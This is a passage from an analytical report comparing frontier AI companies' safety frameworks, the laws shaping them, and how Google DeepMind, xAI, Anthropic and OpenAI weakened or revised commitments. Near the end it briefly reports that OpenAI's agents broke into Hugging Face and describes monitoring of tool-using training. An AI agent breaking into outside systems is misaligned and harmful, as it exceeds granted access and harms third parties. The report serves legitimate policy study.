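| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Specified dangers, such as weapons help and unsupervised cyberattacks, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in one incident |
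| Thresholds | Measurable tiers of risk, including at least one the model hasn't reached | How the company defines and assesses its thresholds |
| Decision to go ahead | Only if the company determines that the risks are acceptable | How the company reviews its assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use |
| Testing | State-of-the-art methods to draw out abilities, and a full assessment before release | How the company uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards |
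| Security | Enough protection to keep the risks acceptable | How the company protects unreleased weights |

California mostly requires a company to describe its approach to each subject, so a company could comply by accurately describing a weak approach. The European code sets some standards of its own, such as requiring tiers to be measurable, but it still lets the company decide much of what counts as acceptable.

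Other American states have followed. According to Anthropic, New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for catastrophic risks. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is a third state measure in this area.

These laws came too late to explain the original headings. METR (2025) listed nine elements in March 2025, four months before the final version of the European code and six months before California passed SB 53. Companies could have read early drafts of the code, but the first three frameworks predate those drafts. Anthropic also says that the principles behind its policy and others like it helped to inform the laws.

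Shared headings will now be even weaker evidence that companies learn from each other. In August 2025, METR (2025) updated an example framework that anyone can copy, based mainly on the European code and partly on METR's own list of common elements. Companies that start from this template, or from the code itself, will produce similar documents even if they have not read a rival's.

### Whether a legal floor raises or lowers frameworks

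A legal minimum could improve weak frameworks by making companies fill gaps. It could also weaken strong ones, because a company that had promised more than the law requires might decide the legal minimum is enough.

The European code could improve frameworks considerably. Only one of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, Google DeepMind's, covered all four of the code's risks. Most of the others left out manipulation, loss of control or both. The code's requirement for measurable tiers would also be demanding, since eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for thresholds expressed in numbers.

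Some signs suggest that companies have started to respond. Google DeepMind's version dates from September 2025, two months after the final code, although SaferAI lowered its marks for other parts of the same revision. The laws are also a likely cause of the fuller frameworks that five leading developers had published by June 2026, but the developers' models had also become more capable, which would have required some revision anyway.

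SB 53 may do the least to improve the weakest frameworks. SaferAI gave its three lowest total scores to Magic, Naver and Cohere. Anthropic notes that the law exempts smaller companies, and Magic and Cohere may well be small enough that it doesn't require them to add anything to their frameworks.

#### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic is the best case for studying how a legal minimum affects a strong framework, because it now has two documents. On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, it announced a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI models and loss of control, and includes capability tiers, safeguards, protection of model weights and responses to safety incidents. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary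 statement of what best practice should be.

The compliance document requires more of Anthropic on cyberattacks than the voluntary policy did at the time. The policy listed them only as a danger that needed more investigation, with no capability threshold. The compliance document describes how Anthropic assesses and reduces the risk, using a system of tiers. The law seems to have filled a gap in the highest-scoring framework of the twelve. But Anthropic says much of the document reflects what it had been doing for years, so the change may be mainly in what it wrote down.

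Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because they considered it more comprehensive overall. But California fines developers for violating the framework that the law requires, which for Anthropic is the compliance document. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would probably not lead to a fine. SaferAI's 34% therefore covers promises that may not be enforceable, and a regulator would need a separate score for the compliance document.

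Separating the two documents also makes the voluntary one easier to weaken. When Anthropic introduced the compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 would ensure that companies couldn't abandon their transparency practices "quietly". Two months later, it openly removed its promise to pause unilaterally and explained why at length, which was consistent with its argument about the law. But SB 53 requires companies to describe how they decide on releases, not to promise that they will stop, so it can make such a change visible without preventing it.

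Anthropic's explanation contains one piece of direct evidence that the law's approach influenced its policy. The new version replaces some commitments with "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals, and Anthropic says this borrows from the transparency approach it has supported in legislation. This brings the policy closer to the law in style, but the policy still goes beyond the legal minimum. Anthropic also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months and to have outsiders review them in certain circumstances, and it says its public goals are much more detailed than existing laws require.

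The law should not be blamed for the loss of the pause commitment, because Anthropic gave other reasons, including slow government action and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. Showing that the legal floor was responsible would require evidence that Anthropic would have kept the commitment if SB 53 had not passed. Its stated reasons suggest the opposite, since it wanted more government action.

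The 2026 updates nonetheless brought some frameworks closer together from both directions. The gap between the Future of Life Institute's grades for Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks narrowed between December 2025 and July 2026. About half of the change came from a higher grade for Meta, and the rest came from a lower grade for Google DeepMind, which had the stronger framework. The grades can't establish that the two frameworks converged, because the panel's membership had changed, but they show why a narrower gap isn't necessarily an improvement.

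### Companies without a framework

The common minimum includes only companies that have published a framework. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight leading developers against the measures in the European code, but listed frameworks for only five. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had none, and still had none in mid-2026. Mistral hadn't published a full framework by then either.

If these four companies were added to the twelve, capability thresholds would appear in at most ten of sixteen cases instead of nine of twelve, even if Mistral turned out to have them. Only safeguards, oversight, updates and possibly weight security could still reach three quarters.

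Mistral signed the Seoul pledge and, as a French company, is directly subject to European law. A developer that follows the EU's code of practice gives its framework to the AI Office, so Mistral could have a fuller framework than the public has seen. If so, only regulators could judge whether it meets the minimum, because raters wouldn't have access to it.

Z.ai signed the pledge too, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, a Carnegie article in METR's list of resources, covers how a separate set of Chinese commitments mirrors the Seoul ones. Convergence on general promises therefore extends to China, but none of the three companies has yet published which abilities it would consider too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards.

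## Where developers weakened their commitments

A developer can weaken its framework by changing a few words, and not every company lists its changes. Readers can find them by comparing each clause in the old version with its counterpart in the new one. A clause is weaker if it allows the company to do something the old wording ruled out, even if the new wording sounds more serious. Readers can then check whether the company gave a reason for the change and which of its scores moved. They should also look for old clauses with no counterpart, because a deleted promise is easier to miss than a softened one.

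### Google DeepMind's versions 2.0 and 3.0

Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0 in September 2025, while Stelling and colleagues were still scoring the twelve companies. They compared the two versions and listed the changes that had lowered the framework's score.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Accelerating progress, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Weaker |
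| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition | Weaker |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Names particular kinds of help, such as with "dual-use scientific protocols" | "uplift in reference scenarios" | Vaguer, perhaps only reworded |
| Updating safety cases | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Weaker |
| Monitoring after release | Four named sources of evidence | "post-market monitoring" | Weaker |
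| Risk compared with rivals | No provision | Can help to justify a release | Weaker |
| Oversight | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" | Weaker |

(A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable.)

In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind removed both the number and the baseline from its threshold for AI research. In a hypothetical case where AI progress ran at a speed of 1 from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.8 by 2026, a model that raised the speed to 2 would meet version 2.0's example threshold. Under version 3.0, the company could include recent years in the historical rate and wait until progress doubled again, to 3.6. The old figure was only an example, so the company already had some freedom to use a different one, but outsiders could have asked why it did.

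The change to the weapons threshold is harder to classify. A threshold based on help in a "reference scenario" could be as strict as the old one, or stricter, depending on the scenarios. Outsiders would have to see the scenarios to know.

The table also leaves out what Google DeepMind added. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with extending its framework to manipulation, misaligned models and internal use. At least the coverage of manipulation was in place by December 2025, when METR found it in version 3.0. Neither the table nor the company's list of new risks shows that the revision both weakened commitments and extended the framework.

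Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes they listed. They acknowledge that the company may have learned that its old thresholds were badly set, or may have simplified the public text while its internal rules stayed the same or became stricter. A change log that explained each change would let outsiders tell these cases apart.

The revision lowered Google DeepMind's marks for its thresholds, its risk tolerance, its monitoring of safeguards and the bodies that advise its management. Its total was 20% both in July 2025, before the revision, and in the later paper. Some criteria changed in between, but the totals do not show that the company had weakened six clauses. Its mark for monitoring whether its safeguards still work remained the highest of the twelve companies, at 75%. Stelling and colleagues support that mark by quoting the passage in which Google DeepMind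 had changed "will" to "may".

### xAI's draft and final version

In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI committed to having external red teams test its safeguards. In the final version, from August, it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. xAI also promised in the draft to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency, but in the final version it wrote "we may notify". Stelling and colleagues found the same shift from "would" to "may" throughout the document.

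Comparing each draft clause with its final version requires judgement, as one of the smaller edits shows. xAI's draft referred to "qualified" red teams, and the final version refers to "vetted and qualified" ones. Vetting could lead to better testers, or it could give xAI a reason to turn testers away. The second reading is more natural because the clause now begins with "may".

xAI did tighten one rule, by turning the draft's example limit on lying under pressure into a requirement.

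xAI's draft was its only framework for six months and was in force when the company released Grok 4. Dropping a promise from it can therefore reasonably be called a retreat, though a defender of xAI could argue that a company can't retreat from a draft. xAI removed the promise of outside tests in the final framework, which it published on the same day as the Grok 4 model card. Readers could first have noticed that day that xAI hadn't reported any such tests. The timing may be a coincidence, but it illustrates why Stelling and colleagues want companies to explain changes that they make close to a release.

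They lowered xAI's marks for outside verification of its safeguards, repetition of its tests by others, auditing, emergency procedures and information sharing.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic made a much larger change and explained it. Before version 3.0, the company described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Under those earlier versions, Anthropic would pause if a model reached a new capability level before the matching safeguards were ready.

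In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund trace the history of an exception to Anthropic's promise. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act. The promise therefore depended on rivals' behaviour well before Anthropic dropped it, though many people took it to be unconditional.

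| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training and deployment | No such promise | Weaker |
| Protecting weights from state-backed hackers | Required at a higher capability level | A recommendation to the whole industry | Weaker |
| Safeguards set out in advance | For two levels beyond current models | For the next level only | Weaker |
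| Automated AI research | First threshold at the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at two years of progress in one | Weaker |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Removed | Weaker |
| Sabotage by AI models | No category of its own | A new category | Stronger |
| Current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic could lower them if rivals lacked them | Promised whatever rivals do | Stronger |
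| Rivals' better safeguards | No provision | Anthropic will try to match them at similar cost | Stronger |

Under its old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals had weaker ones. The central change is that it now starts with more modest safeguards and will add stronger ones if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic weakened its promise about models that didn't yet exist, but Williams and Freund stress that it didn't remove any protection already in place.

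Anthropic also added three ways for outsiders to follow its work. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of non-binding goals, such as better automated attacks on its own safeguards, and Anthropic will grade its own progress on them. In the Risk Reports, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why it went ahead. Outside experts will review some of these reports nearly or fully unredacted. This review is compulsory only if a model is "highly capable", which means roughly that it could replace large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields, and if Anthropic has heavily redacted the public version of the report. Anthropic said in February that its models didn't yet require such a review, though it was running pilots.

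### Whether Anthropic should have kept the promise

Anthropic gave three reasons for weakening its commitments. First, it had expected that clear evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the tests turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, yet those tests don't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models had already arrived. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Third, one company may be unable to build some of the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security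 community.

Williams and Freund also argue that Anthropic had a reason to conclude that a model hadn't reached a high threshold, because declaring that it had would have forced the company to pay for very costly safeguards or to pause. In their view, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and then used the exit, or dropped the promise and said why. Under the second option, Anthropic would have benefited from arguing that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They prefer the third, although their first reaction to the new policy was "rather negative".

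The best case against the change is that the promise was useful even if Anthropic might not have kept it. A company that releases a model after promising to pause has to answer to the press, its own staff and perhaps a regulator. A pause would also have shown governments that the danger was serious more convincingly than any document can. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could publish a report that calls the risk to the world unacceptably high, release the model anyway and still fully comply. Williams and Freund concede that such a report wouldn't get the same reaction as a pause. They also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without adopting the reports and roadmaps.

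Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really stop, and if they are right, the change reduced safety less than it seems to have. The incentive argument is also persuasive, since a company will admit to a danger more readily when the admission has milder consequences for it. But this also means that less happens after the admission. Honesty is a reason to state openly which promises depend on what rivals do, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic made so few that don't. Williams and Freund suggest some that would be easy to keep, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases a model above a certain level.

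Events since February partly support both sides. One goal in Anthropic's roadmap was to build an internal method that finds as many ways around the company's weapons filters as all the participants in its public bug bounty. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. So a nonbinding goal can still lead a company to do the work, at least when the goal doesn't hold up a release. But Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

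Anthropic has also slowed down without having promised to. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, because it had raised its safety and security standards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called this a substantial delay in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Supporters can reasonably say that conduct matters more than wording, but critics can answer that Anthropic chose the standard, the length of the delay and when to announce it, and could have chosen not to delay at all.

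Amodei had a similar argument in October with Nathan Calvin, who listed version 3.0 among his reasons to doubt the company. Amodei replied by listing decisions that had cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly but thinks circumstances forced some of them.

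### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic's safety framework used to include a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax a commitment if rivals don't observe a similar one. Four leading developers have had some version of this clause.

| Company | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before version 3.0 | "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" | It might lower its required safeguards |
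| OpenAI, since April 2025 | "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | It may lower them on three conditions |
| Google DeepMind, since September 2025 | "marginal risk increases relative to competitors" | It may use the comparison to justify a release |
| Meta | "would uniquely enable" | The threshold doesn't apply if other models can do the same |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most carefully limited clause. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, then judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Meta's wording has no such conditions. Because the comparison is part of Meta's threshold, the company would never have to announce that it was using it.

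When OpenAI introduced its clause, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release anything above "medium risk". The clause clearly weakens OpenAI's commitment. Dropping the "medium risk" limit may be partly a change in wording, since OpenAI now rates a model's abilities and its safeguards separately, and a very capable model with good safeguards might pose only a moderate risk.

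### When matching becomes a race to the bottom

Whether these clauses lower standards depends on how far below a rival each company may go. Suppose companies A and B both start with safeguards at 10 on a ten-point scale, and each lowers its safeguards whenever its framework allows and never raises them. B's safeguards then slip to 8, perhaps because of a mistake or a rushed release.

| What the clause allows | A's response | B's next move | Where they end |
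|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the rival | 8 | None | 8 and 8 |
| Going one point below the rival | 7 | 6 | 0 and 0 |
| Staying one point above the rival | 9 | None | 9 and 8 |

If the two companies only match each other, they settle at the lower standard and stay there until one of them slips again. This isn't a race to the bottom, but standards can still sink over the years because each slip lowers both companies' standards and nothing raises them again.

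The race begins when a company is allowed to add a little risk of its own. Each time a company sets its safeguards one point below its rival's, the increase in risk looks small, but the lower level becomes the baseline for the next step, until neither company has any safeguards left. B doesn't have to weaken its safeguards first, since A could go from 10 to 9 on the first day. A clause that permits "small" or "marginal" increases in risk allows this race unless the company also sets a fixed limit. OpenAI's third condition prevents it, provided the company measures its rival's safeguards correctly.

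#### Why a matching clause can also help

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, defends flexible thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, it argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

Suppose, in the same example, that each company earns 3 a month while both have strong safeguards and 2 while both have weak ones. If only one has weak safeguards, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Over a year in which both keep strong safeguards, B earns 36. If A's thresholds are fixed, B can earn 48 by weakening its safeguards. If A weakens its safeguards too after a month, B earns 4 + 11 × 2 = 26, which is 10 less than if both had kept strong safeguards.

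So the threat of matching can keep both companies careful, but only if they notice each other's cuts. If A takes n months to respond, B earns 4n + 2(12 − n) = 24 + 2n, which exceeds the 36 it would earn by staying careful once n is greater than six. A rater that spots a weakened clause within weeks makes such cuts less profitable. It can't do this for unpublished cuts in security or testing, and a third company that ignores everyone else would still lead the other two to make cuts.

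The Forum's argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a pathogen, a second company prevents little harm by having its own model refuse to explain it. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because a rival's poorly controlled model doesn't make another one any less dangerous, and two such models are probably worse than one.

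Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies may need some way to coordinate, and by mid-2026 the companies were saying so too. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive would support a pause. All three made this conditional on other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. These offers resemble a competitor clause applied to the whole industry, and they don't commit any company to act without an agreement.

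### What the ratings did

The raters made these retreats much easier to see. Google DeepMind and xAI hadn't explained theirs, and the SaferAI comparison shows regulators and journalists exactly which words changed. The institute's finding that four leading companies had weakened their pause commitments became the headline of an Axios article. The institute's reviewers described a "moving goalpost" and argued that the retreats had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

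That judgement fairly describes the four companies together, but Anthropic's version 3.0 can't have started the trend. OpenAI added its competitor clause ten months earlier and Google DeepMind five months earlier. If Anthropic set an example, it was more likely with the wider exit clause in its second version, which came before both. All three companies also faced the same commercial pressure, which could have led them to similar clauses without copying.

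Weakening their commitments barely lowered the companies' grades. Google DeepMind's total score from SaferAI didn't change, and xAI's fell by two points. Anthropic kept first place and its C+ in the Index, where its score fell from 2.67 to 2.66.

This is defensible, because a grade describes the whole company, Anthropic had added reports and goals as well as removing a promise, and its framework was still more detailed than its rivals'. But a company considering dropping a commitment will look at what happened to the last one that did. If raters want to discourage companies from weakening commitments, they could publish a list of withdrawn promises beside each grade, with the old wording, the new wording and the company's reason. Readers could then see a reversal that doesn't show up in the average, and the grade could still measure overall quality.

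The institute also asked Anthropic to "reverse the RSP 3.0 walk-back". Anthropic has revised its policy since February, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists the changes under five headings. The changes include new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons, and new rules on redaction and review. None of the headings concerns a pause commitment. A rater would have to compare the new thresholds with the February ones, as SaferAI did for Google DeepMind, to tell whether they are stricter.

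### OpenAI's rewrite after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI is the other company whose framework has been in question since August 2026. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. If a model reached that level before the update, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. AI Lab Watch pointed out at the time, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that the company hadn't yet worked out what those safeguards would be.

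On 7 August OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have Critical abilities in cyberattacks, a few weeks after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections described in its *Safety overview* (2026). It doesn't appear to have published the new framework by early December.

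It is hard to say whether OpenAI followed its rule on halting development. It stopped one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and paused many other uses of Astra until they met new security requirements. Work that already met them continued. If those requirements count as the "specified" safeguards, OpenAI followed the rule. But the framework contains no Critical standard, so OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether it had met it.

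Nearly all the practices OpenAI has announced since then are stricter than before. It now monitors all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools, and estimates that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity itself. If the monitoring staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI also says that frontier training should have no live internet access, and that it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because meeting the company's safety standards required more time.

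OpenAI's stated practice has become stronger while its written framework has stayed the same. The new version could still be weaker than the old one. Readers should check first whether OpenAI keeps the instruction to halt development at the Critical level. That instruction was easy to write when no model was close to the level, but it would be harder to follow now. They should also check whether OpenAI keeps the three conditions on its competitor clause, and whether the new reviews and monitoring appear as commitments or only as descriptions of current practice.

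Like Anthropic, OpenAI now has a separate framework for its legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the two frameworks together describe the company's practices, and that the Preparedness Framework covers cases where OpenAI goes beyond what the law requires and may define catastrophic risk differently. Raters will have to read both documents, and, as with Anthropic, it matters which one contains a promise.

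Both companies now say they want rules that bind everyone. OpenAI has proposed shared standards under which each company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed level of ability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI argued that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had paused without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits. But Mathur reports that under Amodei's proposals of 30 November, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model whose risks they considered unacceptable, so a developer could no longer get out of a pause by rewriting its own policy.
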